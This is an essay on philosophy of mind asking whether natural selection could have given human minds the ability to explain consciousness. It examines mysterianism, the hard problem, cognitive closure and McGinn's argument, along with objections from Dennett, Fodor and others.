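# Could natural selection have equipped minds to understand consciousness?

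## What understanding consciousness would require

Nobody has yet explained how brain activity produces experiences such as seeing colours, feeling pain and tasting food. Some philosophers suspect that nobody ever will. Their view, called mysterianism, is that consciousness has a natural explanation that human minds cannot reach. One reason they give is that natural selection shaped the human brain around survival and reproduction, and the ability to work out how brains produce experience would have helped with neither.

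Whether the biology supports mysterianism depends partly on what natural selection tends to produce and on what would count as understanding consciousness. Such understanding is easy to confuse with several less demanding abilities.

### Experience and the hard problem

The word "consciousness" has several everyday uses, as when people lose consciousness under anaesthetic or become conscious of a dripping tap. The dispute about mysterianism concerns phenomenal consciousness, or experience for short, meaning what it is like for a subject to be in a state. When someone bites into a slice of lemon, acid reaches receptors on the tongue, signals run to the brain, the mouth waters and the face puckers. A physiologist with good enough instruments could record all these events. The person also tastes something sour, and the sourness, as that person feels it, is the experience.

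The phrase "what it is like" comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel's essay *What is it like to be a bat?* (1974), in which he wrote that an organism has conscious states only if "there is something it is like to be that organism". Most bats find their way by sonar, a sense that humans lack. A zoologist can study a bat's ears and brain in great detail, but grasping what sonar is like for the bat seems to require the bat's own point of view. Science usually makes progress by leaving particular points of view behind, which is why a Martian without eyes could still learn what lightning is. Nagel doubted that this approach could work for experience, because it is unclear what would remain of experience without the point of view.

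Two decades later, *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* gave the difficulty its usual name, the "hard problem". Chalmers began with what he called the "easy" problems, which he expected to take a century or two to solve. They include how a brain tells one stimulus from another, how it gets access to its own internal states, how it reports those states and how it controls behaviour. Each concerns how a system performs some function, which can be explained by describing a mechanism that performs it. Biologists explained the gene this way, by showing how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on. Anyone who still asked what made it a gene would have misunderstood the word.

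The hard problem is the question of why and how physical processes in a brain come with experience at all. Someone could know the whole mechanism by which a brain distinguishes lemon juice from milk and produces the word "sour", and still ask, without any misunderstanding, why tasting lemon juice feels like anything.

Chalmers applied this reasoning to a theory that Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed in 1990. They suggested that the basis of consciousness lies in oscillations of 35 to 75 hertz in the cerebral cortex, which might bind separate pieces of information, such as an object's colour and shape. If they were right about the binding, the theory would explain how a brain joins up information about a red ball, but not why anyone sees the ball as vividly red. A perfect match between the oscillations and people's experiences would not explain that either. So even a complete catalogue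 of which brain events go with which experiences is not yet an understanding of consciousness.

### The explanatory gap

Some years before Chalmers, the American philosopher Joseph Levine had suggested what such a catalogue is missing. He compared the statement that heat is the motion of molecules with the similar-looking statement that pain is the firing of C-fibres, thin nerve fibres that philosophers often use as a stand-in for whatever the brain is doing when someone is in pain.

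People first knew heat by its effects, such as making mercury expand, some gases rise and skin feel warm. Levine (1983), in *Materialism and Qualia*, argued that once physics and chemistry show how moving molecules could produce these effects, there is nothing more about heat to understand. Pain also has effects, since it warns of damage and makes people avoid whatever caused it, and the firing of C-fibres explains how the body does this. But pain also has a feel, and nothing about the firing of a nerve fibre makes it fit that feel better than some other one. Physical descriptions apparently fail to make it intelligible why a state feels as it does, and Levine called this shortfall the explanatory gap.

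He made the same point with fruit and vegetables. One kind of brain process goes on when a person looks at a ripe apple, and another when the person looks at a cucumber. It seems just as easy to imagine the experiences swapped, so that the process for the apple came with an experience of green. But nobody who is clear about what heat is can imagine it separated from molecular motion.

Because of this gap, researchers could not tell whether aliens who behave exactly as humans in pain do, but whose nervous systems run on fluid and valves, feel what humans feel. If researchers knew what makes C-fibre firing hurt, they could check whether the valves have the same feature. Without that knowledge, Levine argued, there is no principled way to decide how similar to a human a creature must be before it shares human pain. An explanation of experience would settle such cases, whereas a list of correlations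 in humans does not.

One could reply that explanations have to stop somewhere. Physicists cannot derive the strength of gravity from anything deeper, yet we do not find falling apples mysterious as a result. Levine answered that facts with no deeper explanation are tolerable at the bottom level of physics, but that it would be odd to find one in highly organised systems such as brains, the only places where experience appears. This is a reason to look for an explanation of experience, but it does not prove that one exists.

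Neither Levine nor Nagel concluded that materialism, the view that everything is physical, is false. Nagel thought that nobody yet has any conception of how it could be true. He also allowed that the limits of human nature might permanently keep people from some kinds of understanding, an idea philosophers now call cognitive closure. Others doubt that the gap is real. Papineau (2011) attributes the impression of a gap to a stubborn intuition that mind and matter are different things. Illusionists go further and deny that experience exists in the form it seems to have.

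### What natural selection favours

The biological half of the argument needs only the basic theory of natural selection, which *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) sets out for psychologists. Members of a species vary, offspring inherit some of the differences, and some inherited differences lead their bearers to leave more offspring. Where nuts are the main food, finches whose beaks crack them well are more likely to live long enough to breed, so the next generation contains more birds with such beaks. Over many generations the beak becomes typical of the species. It is then an adaptation, a trait that spread because it helped its bearers survive or reproduce.

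Organisms also have many by-products, which are traits or abilities that exist because of selection for something else. Bones are white because they contain a great deal of calcium. Selection presumably favoured calcium because it makes bones strong, and the colour came with it. Buss and colleagues compare by-products to the heat from a reading lamp's bulb, which the bulb was not designed to produce. Biologists disagree about how much of an organism selection can explain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Adaptationism* entry describes, but they accept the distinction between adaptations and by-products.

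Natural selection acts only on existing variants, and only through their effects on reproduction at the time. So no feature of the Stone Age brain could have evolved because it would later be useful for philosophy.

Selection also does not favour knowledge for its own sake. Pain, for example, is a poor measure of tissue damage. Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, ask why so much pain seems excessive, given that people can often take painkillers without coming to harm. They answer with what they call the smoke detector principle. An unnecessary pain usually does little harm, but ignoring a real injury can lead to the loss of a limb or death, so when the danger is uncertain, selection favours a system that gives many false alarms.

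Natural selection can still favor minds that track the truth. In *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains*, Wilkins and Griffiths point out that the human brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its oxygen. An organ that uses so much energy must bring some benefit, and they argue that the benefit is mostly a matter of getting things right. An animal that acts as if the river is to the left will drink only if the river is there. They see tracking the truth as one of the ways animals succeed in reproducing, much like efficient breathing.

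Wilkins and Griffiths qualify their conclusion by writing that organisms do best when they get "as much relevant truth as they can afford". A belief about a river is relevant to a thirsty animal, but it is much less obvious what use a hunter-gatherer would have had for a correct theory of how neurons give rise to the taste of water. They also note that selection did not favour human cognitive faculties for their ability to do calculus or to track the truth about quantum particles, and people now do both. The lack of selection for an ability therefore does not show that people lack it.

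### Four abilities

When people ask whether evolution could have equipped minds to understand consciousness, they can slide between four abilities without noticing:

- Having an experience, such as feeling a pain.
- Detecting and using one's own states, as when someone notices that a pain is getting worse and rests.
- Reporting those states to others.
- Explaining how the experience arises from a brain.

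Chalmers lists detecting and reporting one's own states among the easy problems. Both are functions that a mechanism could perform. Solving the hard problem would require explaining experience itself.

Explaining how the body responds to a burn is far from explaining why the burn hurts. Suppose that ten thousand years ago a potter picked up a pot too soon after firing, dropped it, and felt her hand hurt. The process inside her body is reasonably well known. Specialised nerve cells in the skin, called nociceptors, convert the heat into electrical signals, which pass through the spinal cord and reach the brain by several routes at once, as van Strien and Hollmann (2025) describe in *Pain Perception and Modulation*.

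She also uses the pain. She keeps the hand still, notices the next morning that it is less sore, and waits another day before going back to work. She tells her sister, who fetches cold water and is more careful around the kiln from then on. Nesse and Schulkin give reasons to think that behaviour like this benefited human ancestors. People born without the capacity for pain build up damage to their skin and joints and die early. Pain keeps an injured part still while it heals, and it can alert others to danger or to someone's need for help.

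The potter has never heard of nerves. If her sister asked how a burnt hand could give rise to the feeling of pain, she would have no answer or a false one. Her ignorance does not dull the pain, delay her in resting the hand, or make her complaints less convincing. Similarly, a driver can read a fuel gauge and stop for petrol in time without knowing how an engine works.

Scientists now know much more about pain than the potter did. Van Strien and Hollmann report that no brain region deals exclusively with pain, which emerges from widespread activity that differs from one occasion to the next. Findings like these help to explain how the potter's brain registered the injury, protected her hand and got her talking. But a neuroscientist who understood them all could still ask Levine's question of why that activity should hurt.

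The other three abilities can also occur without one another. Nerve signals about possible damage make people shift their posture all day without feeling pain, and people can feel pain in a limb they have lost, where no injury is sending signals. The International Association for the Study of Pain notes in its 2020 definition of pain that being unable to communicate does not rule out being in pain, for a human or another animal. Whether a creature could detect and report its injuries without any experience is more contentious. Nagel thought it at least logically possible that robots might behave like people and feel nothing. So an evolutionary explanation of one ability does not automatically explain the others. The benefits of protecting a burnt hand explain why brains detect injuries, but they don't explain why injuries hurt unless the pain itself helps protect the hand. Chalmers left open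 whether experience has a function.

The potter's case shows that explaining experience is a separate ability, which she managed without, but it does not show that she was incapable of it. She could not have explained why clay hardens in a kiln either, and people with brains much like hers eventually did. Her ignorance about pain might be similar, and end with more time and better instruments, or it might reflect a limit in the kind of mind she had, which people still have today.

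Suppose that natural selection favoured ancestors who had experiences, who were good at detecting and using their own states, or who could report those states to others. Would selection for any of these traits also have given their descendants the ability to explain how experience arises from a brain?

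## The evolutionary argument, premise by premise

### Darwin's doubt

Charles Darwin had a related worry, although his subject was the origin of the universe. In 1881 he was reading *The Creed of Science* by the philosopher William Graham, who held that the laws of nature imply a purpose. Darwin could not see why they should. He shared Graham's conviction that the universe is not the result of chance, but he was unsure whether to trust it. In *To William Graham 3 July 1881*, he wrote that "the horrid doubt always arises" whether the convictions of the human mind, which developed from the minds of lower animals, are at all trustworthy. He asked whether anyone would trust the convictions of a monkey's mind, if a monkey has any.

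Wollen (2021), in *Darwin's "horrid" doubt, in context*, compared this letter with Darwin's other letters and his autobiography and found that Darwin distrusted beliefs about very abstract matters, such as the existence of God, and beliefs that people reach by intuition without evidence. Writers often quote the letter as though he doubted everything that people believe. In another letter, *To T. H. Farrer 28 August 1881*, Darwin told the civil servant Thomas Farrer that he had little faith in human intuitions because the mind developed from minds like those of animals, and that he could not doubt this development. He could hardly have written that if he distrusted every human belief. He also expressed pride in what science had achieved over the previous half century.

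According to Wollen, Graham replied that he knew of arguments against relying on human intuitions but could not see how descent from animals made those arguments any stronger. The evolutionary argument about consciousness faces the same challenge, since minds might have limits however they came about.

Darwin had used a dog instead of a monkey 21 years earlier, in an 1860 letter to the American botanist Asa Gray. He called the question of whether a good God designed the world too profound for the human intellect, and added that "A dog might as well speculate on the mind of Newton." A dog cannot reach the truth about Newton's physics because it has no beliefs about it, whereas a monkey's convictions shouldn't be trusted because they might be false. Mysterianism puts people in the dog's position about consciousness, but they could still have reliable beliefs about almost everything else.

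### What it means to be closed to a theory

The technical term for the dog's predicament is cognitive closure, which comes from the philosopher Colin McGinn. In the definition that Boudry, Vlerick and Edis quote in *The end of science* (2020), a type of mind is closed to a property or a theory if its procedures for forming concepts cannot extend to grasping the property or understanding the theory.

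Rats, for example, can learn to run many mazes, but not one in which the correct turns come at prime-numbered junctions (the second, third, fifth, seventh and so on). The linguist Noam Chomsky (2014) points out in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding* that more training does not help, because rats lack the concept they would need. Closure is always relative to a kind of mind. People can grasp the prime numbers that are closed to rats, but ants and bees find their way by instinct in ways that people can match only with sophisticated instruments.

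Cognitive closure also means much more than ignorance. Nobody understood the mechanism of heredity before the discovery of DNA's structure, but human minds were capable of finding it out. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, explains that Chomsky calls such questions "problems" and reserves "mysteries" for questions that human minds could never answer. Mysteries are unanswerable because of how human brains work, not because of logic, so scientists from another planet might find the same questions easy. People stuck on a question cannot tell whether it is an unsolved problem or a mystery.

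McGinn's definition also conflates two things that a mind might lack. Boudry and colleagues distinguish representational access, the ability to form a true theory of something, from imaginative understanding, the intuitive sense of grasping that theory. Mathematicians can calculate the number of edges and corners of a tesseract, the four-dimensional equivalent of a cube, along with its other geometrical properties, but they probably can't picture one the way anyone can picture a cube. If scientists one day had a true theory of consciousness that still felt baffling, people would lack imaginative understanding of it, but the claim that they could never reach the theory would be false. Boudry and colleagues object that McGinn claims people can't reach the theory but offers evidence only that they are baffled.

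### Limits that any mind would have

Chomsky regards the existence of mysteries as obvious. The philosopher Owen Flanagan coined the label "new mysterianism" for views like his, and Chomsky answers that "truism" would be a better name. He notes that the genes that enable a human embryo to grow arms, legs and a mammalian visual system also prevent it from growing wings or an insect's visual system. If humans are organisms like any other, he argues, we should expect that what gives them their capacity to think also limits it.

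Chomsky calls the part of the mind we use in scientific inquiry the "science-forming faculty", and he models it on language. On his theory, children can pick up the grammar of their first language from very patchy evidence because they are born knowing the form that human grammars take. The same inborn knowledge would make some logically possible languages impossible for children to pick up in the normal way. A science-forming faculty would similarly make some theories available to us and others unavailable. Endless scientific progress would not refute this, he says, because something can be infinite and still have limits, just as the infinitely many sentences of English include none in Greek.

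This argument depends very little on natural selection. The body grows according to a genetic plan, which would have both scope and limits however it arose. Chomsky has been dismissive of selection as an explanation of the mind. First Things' *The Blind Programmer* (1998) quotes him as accepting that one can safely attribute innate mental structures to natural selection, provided one realises that this amounts to no more than a belief in some naturalistic explanation.

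The philosopher Jerry Fodor made an even more general argument in 1983. He called a mind epistemically bounded if its organisation puts significant limits on the beliefs it can entertain. In Vlerick's reconstruction the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Human minds have a built-in structure.
2. The built-in structure of a mind limits what it can think.
3. A mind with limits of this kind can never entertain some true and important beliefs about the world.
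4. So there are true and important beliefs that human minds can never entertain.

Fodor defended the opening premise by saying that things with no structure, such as bricks, do not learn or have beliefs. He also held that every human concept is either innate or a combination of innate ones. If so, the concepts people are born with determine everything they could ever think, and Fodor saw no guarantee that these include the concepts true science requires. Vlerick finds this view of concepts very implausible, and asks whether Aristotle was really born with the materials for the concept of a proton. But minds could have limits for other reasons. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) describes syntactic, abductive and implementational limits. Roughly, a mind could have all the concepts in a theory and still be unable to put them together, to come up with the theory as a hypothesis, or to carry out the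 thinking with the memory and processing power it has.

Vlerick rejects premise 3, because a limit on how people can represent things need not be a limit on which things they can represent. Even if Fodor is right, he concludes only that there are some truths people cannot grasp, and these might all concern subjects that nobody will ever think to ask about. Neither he nor Chomsky offers a way to tell whether the explanation of consciousness is one of them, and Chomsky does not think that anyone can draw a sharp line between problems and mysteries.

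Fodor's premises also apply to any mind with a structure. If a god had designed human minds, or if they had come together by accident, they would still have a structure, and the rest of the argument would still apply. Graham's challenge to Darwin therefore seems good, because if having one structure rather than another is enough to limit a mind, it is not obvious why anyone should bring up evolution.

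### What evolution adds

Evolution removes one reason to be confident that the human mind can understand nature. Boudry and colleagues quote a line from Galileo's *Dialogue* of 1632, according to which nature first arranged things as she liked and then made the human intellect capable of understanding her. Anyone who believed this could accept that the mind has limits and still expect the important questions to fall well within them. Natural selection does not support that expectation, because it had no aim of making the universe understandable.

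Evolution also suggests where the limits are likely to be. The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker developed this idea in *How the Mind Works* (1997). According to Boudry and colleagues' summary, Pinker describes natural selection as short-sighted and thrifty. It tends to produce solutions that are good enough for an organism's immediate surroundings, rather than ones that work everywhere. If human ancestors could spread their genes without understanding the universe at large, it would have been wasteful to give them the brainpower for it. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, so an ancestor with extra tissue devoted to explaining consciousness would have needed more food and gained nothing in return. Pinker therefore remarks, in a line McGinn quotes in his review *The Know-It-All*, that "our minds are organs, not pipelines to the truth".

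The argument from thrift counts only against abilities that require extra resources, and by-products often require none. Animals didn't have to eat more to have white bones, for example. If explaining consciousness takes only the general reasoning that people used to track animals and make tools, then the ability required no resources beyond what that reasoning already needed. Thrift is a good reason to doubt that humans have a special faculty for explaining consciousness, but it leaves open whether they need one.

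Pinker also argues from trade-offs. In a review of *How the Mind Works*, Campbell quotes him as saying that nobody mocks the eagle for being clumsy on the ground, because a design can excel at one task only by compromising on others. This argument does not depend on how many resources brain tissue requires. The same body that makes the eagle good at flying makes it clumsy on the ground, and people might similarly be bad at understanding consciousness because of how their minds achieve everything else.

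Ten years after the book, in *The Brain*, Pinker (2007) presented mysterianism only as a bet. He wrote that the brain is a product of evolution and has limits, just as animal brains do. People cannot hold a hundred numbers in memory or visualise seven-dimensional space, and perhaps they cannot intuitively grasp why information processing in neurons should give rise to experience. He added that an unborn Darwin or Einstein of consciousness might demolish the theory with a new idea. His two comparisons do not support mysterianism very well, because people have found ways around these limits on memory and imagination. They can write a hundred numbers down, and mathematicians routinely prove theorems about seven-dimensional space.

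Pinker has since changed his position. He told Sobrado (2025), in the interview *Steven Pinker*, that the hard problem is a meaningful conceptual problem but not a meaningful scientific one. He still agreed with McGinn that human explanatory tools do not match the nature of experience. But he suggested that people may have to accept, as a fact about reality "where explanation stops", that it feels like something to be certain brain circuits. If explanation does stop there, mysterianism is false, because there is no further explanation for human minds to miss.

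A simpler version of the evolutionary argument compares humans with other animals. According to Edge's short essay *Mysterianism*, the brightest dog will never master arithmetic and the wisest owl knows nothing of the anatomy of the mice it eats. If every other mind that evolution has produced has limits, it would be close to a miracle if human minds had none. That seems right, and it is a strong argument against people who think that humans can understand everything. But like Fodor's argument, it gives no indication of what the limits are. The comparison is also imperfect, because dogs do not wonder about arithmetic, whereas people can at least state the hard problem and argue about what would count as solving it. Being able to ask a question does not prove that one can answer it, but it does mean that humans are not in quite the same position with consciousness as dogs are with arithmetic.

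### Three strengths of the argument

The claim that evolution did not equip people to understand consciousness can therefore mean several things. All the versions share two premises:

1. Natural selection shaped the human brain by favouring variants that helped their bearers to reproduce.
2. The ability to explain how brains give rise to experience would not have helped human ancestors to reproduce.

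The most cautious way to continue is the no-guarantee version:

3. Selection can guarantee only abilities that helped ancestors to reproduce.
4. So selection does not guarantee that people can explain consciousness.

With a bolder premise one can draw a bolder conclusion. This is the long-odds version:

3. People are unlikely to have a demanding ability that selection never favoured.
4. So people are probably unable to explain consciousness.

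The blocking version goes furthest:

3. Selection gave people ways of thinking that can produce only certain kinds of explanation, and no explanation of those kinds could account for consciousness.
4. So people cannot explain consciousness.

The no-guarantee version needs little evidence beyond ordinary evolutionary biology. Premise 2 is plausible, given how well the potter with the burnt hand managed without an explanation of pain, although some philosophers think that ancestors did need accurate beliefs about their own minds. The conclusion is correspondingly weak. It undermines optimism like that of the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, whom Boudry and colleagues quote as saying that a world in which evolution produces intelligent creatures must be an intelligible one. The parts of the world that ancestors had to deal with must have been fairly intelligible to them, but it doesn't follow that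 the rest is. A reader could still accept the no-guarantee version and expect someone to solve the hard problem soon, since selection did not guarantee that people could work out the age of the Earth either, and geologists did.

The long-odds version depends on how often people turn out to have demanding abilities that selection never favoured, which is hard to estimate. We can easily list successes, such as calculus, chess and reading, and some failures, such as Pinker's example of holding a hundred numbers in memory. But nobody can list the theories that no human is able to think of, so any count will probably make people look more capable than they are. An advocate of long odds would also have to show that explaining consciousness belongs with the failures. Pinker pointed out that people have thought about consciousness and similar questions for millennia without progress. This is some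 evidence, but people also made little progress on heredity for most of history, and we would see much the same record for consciousness if the question were merely very difficult, or if people had needed brain science to make a start on it.

If the long-odds version succeeded, its conclusion would be probable rather than certain, and one successful explanation of consciousness would overturn it. Pinker gave his bet roughly this status.

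Only the blocking version would establish cognitive closure. It is also the hardest to support, because it requires an account of how humans explain things and a reason to think that the explanation of consciousness is of some other kind. We can supply both for rats, since we know what prime numbers are and can watch rats fail to learn the maze. Nobody can do the same for humans, because that would require already knowing the explanation of consciousness and watching people fail to grasp it. An advocate has to argue indirectly, from features of experience and human thought, as McGinn does. Pinker follows him in suggesting that the difficulty may come from a "mismatch" (quoted in Vlerick) between the nature of such problems and the mental apparatus that selection provided.

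In the blocking version, premise 2 matters much less. If human ways of thinking cannot produce the explanation, people cannot reach it, even if it would have been useful to their ancestors. Premise 2 only helps to explain why selection did not remove the obstacle.

Pinker moves between the three versions. He asks why anyone should have expected a mind that natural selection designed "to comprehend all mysteries". Nearly everyone should agree that there was no reason to expect this, but that is only the no-guarantee version. His remarks about thrift support the long-odds version, and the mismatch and the eagle belong with the blocking version. McGinn's review of Pinker covers a similar range. He infers from natural selection that there is "no guarantee" that evolved minds can answer every question they can formulate. But he also says that human intelligence is unlikely ever to resolve certain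 deep mysteries about the mind, including experience, and that human minds are not built to answer such questions even in principle. A reader who agrees with one of these claims can easily think they have agreed with all of them.

### Can evolved minds trust themselves?

All three versions concern what people can come to understand. If selection rewards only useful behaviour, one might also wonder whether people should trust the beliefs they already have. Such doubt would weaken the evolutionary argument too, because its premises are beliefs.

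The American philosopher Alvin Plantinga argued in 1993 that it is self-defeating to believe in both evolution and naturalism, the view that nothing supernatural exists. Wollen sets the argument out in two steps. First, selection can act on a belief only through the behaviour it leads to. Second, false beliefs can lead to behaviour that helps survival. For example, an early hominid named Paul might see a tiger and believe that a cross-country race is about to begin, with the tiger as the starting signal. He would run away and survive, though his belief is false. Plantinga infers that if nothing guided evolution towards reliable minds, the probability that human minds are reliable is either low or impossible to estimate.

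The other step is about what to do on discovering this. Suppose someone looks at a clock, concludes that it is half past twelve, and then learns that the clock stopped months ago. It might still be half past twelve, but the person no longer has a good reason to think so. Plantinga says that people who accept evolution and naturalism have learned something similar about their own minds, and so should stop trusting nearly all their beliefs, including evolution and naturalism. Boudry and colleagues name Thomas Nagel as another writer who argued, in 2012, that evolutionary naturalism defeats itself in this way.

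The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman makes a related argument about perception, that selection favours useful perceptions over true ones. He compares what people see to the icons on a computer screen. A blue rectangular icon helps someone open a file, though the file itself is neither blue nor rectangular. In evolutionary simulations that Hoffman and his colleagues ran, foragers that perceived only a resource's benefit to them could drive out foragers that perceived its quantity. Benefit does not always increase with quantity, since an animal can die from too much water as well as too little.

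Hoffman exempts logic and mathematics, so his claim about perception does not undermine his own reasoning. But he applies the claim to brains. On his view, the neurons people see through microscopes are icons too, so it is no surprise that they fail to explain experience. This resembles the blocking version, except that Hoffman still tries to explain experience, with a theory called conscious realism. Sobrado lists it among the views that would have scientists rethink physicalism to make room for experience.

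Defenders of naturalism reply that selection often does reward truth. Paul's false belief about the race gets him away from one tiger. But he might later find tracks near his camp, or see a tiger asleep, or see one between himself and his child. Each time, he would need a new false belief that happened to produce the right behaviour, whereas the true belief that tigers kill people would help him in all of these situations. Wilkins and Griffiths made the same point about the thirsty animal and the river, and Boudry and Vlerick also defend this view in *Natural Selection Does Care about Truth* (2014).

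A similar reply applies to Hoffman's foragers. Whether water will help or harm an animal depends on how much water there is, so perceptions of benefit must track something real. These perceptions leave out a lot of information, but they are still far from being cut off from the world.

The argument that selection favors true beliefs works well for beliefs about tigers and rivers. It also helps explain how people can begin to do science, by checking theories against what they perceive. It does not extend to explanations of consciousness, because our ancestors had no obvious use for them. A mysterian can therefore accept the argument and hold that selection made people reliable about much of what they believe but left them unable to explain consciousness.

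Some of Plantinga's sympathisers have narrowed his argument. Wollen describes a version by the philosopher Thomas Crisp, who points out that people arrive at beliefs about string theory, relativity and naturalism by abstract reasoning. Selection probably preserved this kind of reasoning because it was useful in the Pleistocene, when survival did not depend on having true beliefs about string theory. Crisp concludes that nobody can say how likely such reasoning is to be reliable on these subjects. This version is much closer to Darwin's own doubt.

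Of the three versions of the evolutionary argument, the long-odds version is the most vulnerable to this. If people are unlikely to have any demanding ability that selection never favoured, they are unlikely to be good at evolutionary biology, since understanding the origin of species never helped an ancestor have more children. But premise 1 comes from evolutionary biology. An advocate can reply that evidence of success outweighs the odds. Biologists have fossils, breeding experiments and DNA comparisons that support one another, and nobody has anything comparable for a theory of consciousness. But then the long odds are only a starting estimate, and progress on consciousness would improve them just as progress in biology did.

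The no-guarantee version avoids self-defeat, because saying that selection did not guarantee an ability does not imply that people lack it or should distrust it. The blocking version also avoids self-defeat, provided that the obstacle is specific to consciousness and does not affect biologists' reasoning. But Darwin's narrower doubt applies to its third premise, that no explanation of a familiar kind could account for experience. This claim is very abstract, no experiment has established it, and much of its appeal comes from how things seem to people when they think about their own experience.

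## Why consciousness in particular: McGinn's argument

The best-known attempt to support the blocking version of the argument dates from 1989, when McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?*, argued that some natural property makes the brain conscious and that human minds can never form a concept of it. He called this property P. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some natural property of the brain, P, explains how the brain produces experience.
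2. Introspection cannot give people the concept of P.
3. Perceiving the brain cannot give it to them either.
4. Nor can inference from what they perceive.
5. People have no other way to form the concept.
6. So human minds are cognitively closed to P, and to any theory that depends on it.

McGinn calls minds biological products, but natural selection does not appear in these premises.

### Does P exist?

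McGinn supports the existence of P by comparing consciousness with life. Living things arose from lifeless matter, and biologists expect this to have a natural explanation, whether or not anyone ever finds it, rather than treating it as a miracle or a brute fact. McGinn thinks we should treat consciousness the same way, as one more biological development. If we had the theory that involves P, the link between brain and experience would look no more remarkable than the link between the liver and bile.

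McGinn's view falls between functionalism and dualism. Functionalists think a state is mental because of the causal role it plays, and they believe this role explains consciousness. Descartes and other dualists thought nothing natural could explain it, and brought in an immaterial soul. McGinn agrees with the functionalists that the explanation is natural, and with the dualists that no known property of the brain supplies it.

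Jerry Fodor, whose argument for limits on the mind McGinn draws on, thought the comparison with life was too generous. To be alive, he wrote in *Too hard for our kind of mind* (London Review of Books), is to be able to do certain things, such as eating and healing wounds. So we can say what a theory of life has to explain without using the word "life". But it is unclear whether there is anything a creature can do only if it has experiences, so we cannot do the same for a theory of consciousness. The success of biology is therefore weaker evidence that P exists than it first appears.

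The question might also be a bad one. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, compare looking for a principle that gets mind out of matter to trying to explain how an eternal soul enters and leaves a body. The soul's journey has no natural explanation because it never happens. Pinker's recent suggestion that explanation stops at certain brain circuits would also leave nothing for P to explain. If either view is right, people will never find P, but only because it doesn't exist. McGinn rejects both views mainly because he finds it implausible that experience is unreal or that its connection with the brain has no explanation.

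### Looking inward

Premise 2 is the least controversial. When the potter with the burnt hand attends to her pain, she can tell that it throbs and that it is worse than it was an hour ago. She learns nothing about her nerves, let alone how they make the hand throb. In McGinn's terms, introspection gives her access to one end of the link between mind and brain, but not to the link itself. Paying closer attention would not help, and neither would analysing the concept of pain, just as nobody could have worked out how life arises by analysing the meaning of "life".

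McGinn adds an argument based on Nagel's bats. A complete theory of how brains produce experiences would explain how a bat's brain produces what it is like to use sonar. To understand that explanation, a person would have to understand the experience itself. But we can form concepts only of the kinds of experience we have ourselves, which is why someone blind from birth cannot grasp what red looks like. So no human could understand the part of the theory about bats, and therefore no human could have the complete theory.

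Even if this argument works, it rules out only a general theory of consciousness. A theory of human experience would still be possible, and most people would call that a great success.

The argument also has a weak step, because a theory can refer to an experience without giving its readers that experience. A scientist who was born blind could learn that orange looks more like red than green does, and could predict which colours people will confuse in dim light. She would have true beliefs about what sighted people experience, and might explain much of it in terms of their eyes and brains. Some philosophers would answer that she understands only the structure of colour experience, and that its feel still needs explaining. But then the bat argument depends on a prior view about what an explanation of experience must provide. Dennett (1991), in *The Brain and its Boundaries*, his review of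 McGinn's collected papers, complains that McGinn treats the cases of the blind man and the bat as obvious when they are neither obvious nor established.

### Looking at the brain

A surgeon looking at an awake patient's exposed brain can see its folded surface, and its cells under a microscope, but not the patient's experience of tasting lemon. McGinn takes it as obvious that we cannot perceive experiences by observing a brain. It is less obvious that we cannot perceive P, since P might be a visible feature whose importance nobody has noticed.

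McGinn asks readers to think of anything they could perceive in a brain that would remove the mystery of consciousness. He expects them to fail, just as they would fail to think of a visible feature of a rock that would show it was conscious. He argues that the senses present things in space, with shapes, sizes and positions. These properties explain why water is liquid, because molecules and puddles both take up space, and many molecules sliding past one another make up a puddle that flows. Experiences do not seem to consist of smaller things arranged in space, so he concludes that no spatial property could explain them, and that people cannot perceive P, the property that does.

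Dennett objects to McGinn's method. In two crucial pages of McGinn's paper he counted seven uses of the word "seem", each introducing a claim that a cognitive scientist would dispute. He points out that computer simulations had recently allowed researchers to take seriously hypotheses that nobody could have framed a few years before. People also cannot do long division without training and, usually, a pencil. Failing to imagine a solution from an armchair is therefore weak evidence about what we could think of with better tools.

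The philosopher Erhan Demircioğlu raises a different problem, which is that the argument for this premise undermines the claim that P is natural. McGinn classes Descartes's dualism as supernatural. *Against McGinn's Mysterianism* (Demircioğlu 2016) argues that dualism is supernatural because it claims that nothing spatial could produce a mind, and that McGinn makes the same claim. Demircioğlu adds that a theory of how one thing gives rise to another has to find something the two have in common, and that it is hard to see what a non-spatial property could have in common with the rest of the brain. He accepts that a natural explanation could exist and be out of human reach, but objects that McGinn's particular reason for thinking it out of reach is also a reason for thinking it does not exist.

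McGinn could reply that a property may be natural without being spatial. Physicists treat energy as natural, although it has no shape. This seems a good reply, but it creates trouble for his next premise, because humans have the concept of energy.

### Inferring what nobody can see

McGinn accepts that people can know about things they cannot perceive, including much of what physics studies. So his argument depends on premise 4. He defends that premise with what he calls a principle of homogeneity, according to which we form theoretical concepts by extending concepts of what we observe. We arrived at the concept of a molecule, for instance, by imagining much smaller versions of ordinary objects. If nothing we observe in the brain helps to explain experience, smaller or more complicated things of the same kind will not help either.

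Many scientific concepts do not fit this principle. Pérez (2005), in *Mysteries and Scandals. Transcendental Naturalism and the Future of Philosophy*, gives energy, spin and valence as examples of concepts that scientists did not form by analogy with things in space. Spin is a property of electrons and other particles, but despite the name, nothing is turning. Physicists define it mathematically and measure its effects. She also mentions Chalmers's proposal that information might underlie both the physical world and experience.

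McGinn had written in a later paper that an explanation of consciousness would need a level of description between experience and the physical brain. Dennett replied that this was an excellent description of the software level, which researchers were already using. Two computers with very different circuits can run the same program, so a program is not a spatial arrangement of parts. Although this does not show that researchers have found P, Dennett's example from computer science does show that people can apply concepts to the brain that go well beyond how it looks. Fodor's review quotes McGinn's answer that it remains a mystery how the brain's computations could give rise to consciousness.

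McGinn himself discusses a precedent that is equally awkward for the principle of homogeneity. The seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke thought that perception sharply limits people's ideas of matter, and concluded that they would never reach the true science of matter. McGinn concedes that Locke now looks wrong. But McGinn's principle is a looser version of the limit Locke assumed, and he supports it with little more than the example of the molecule.

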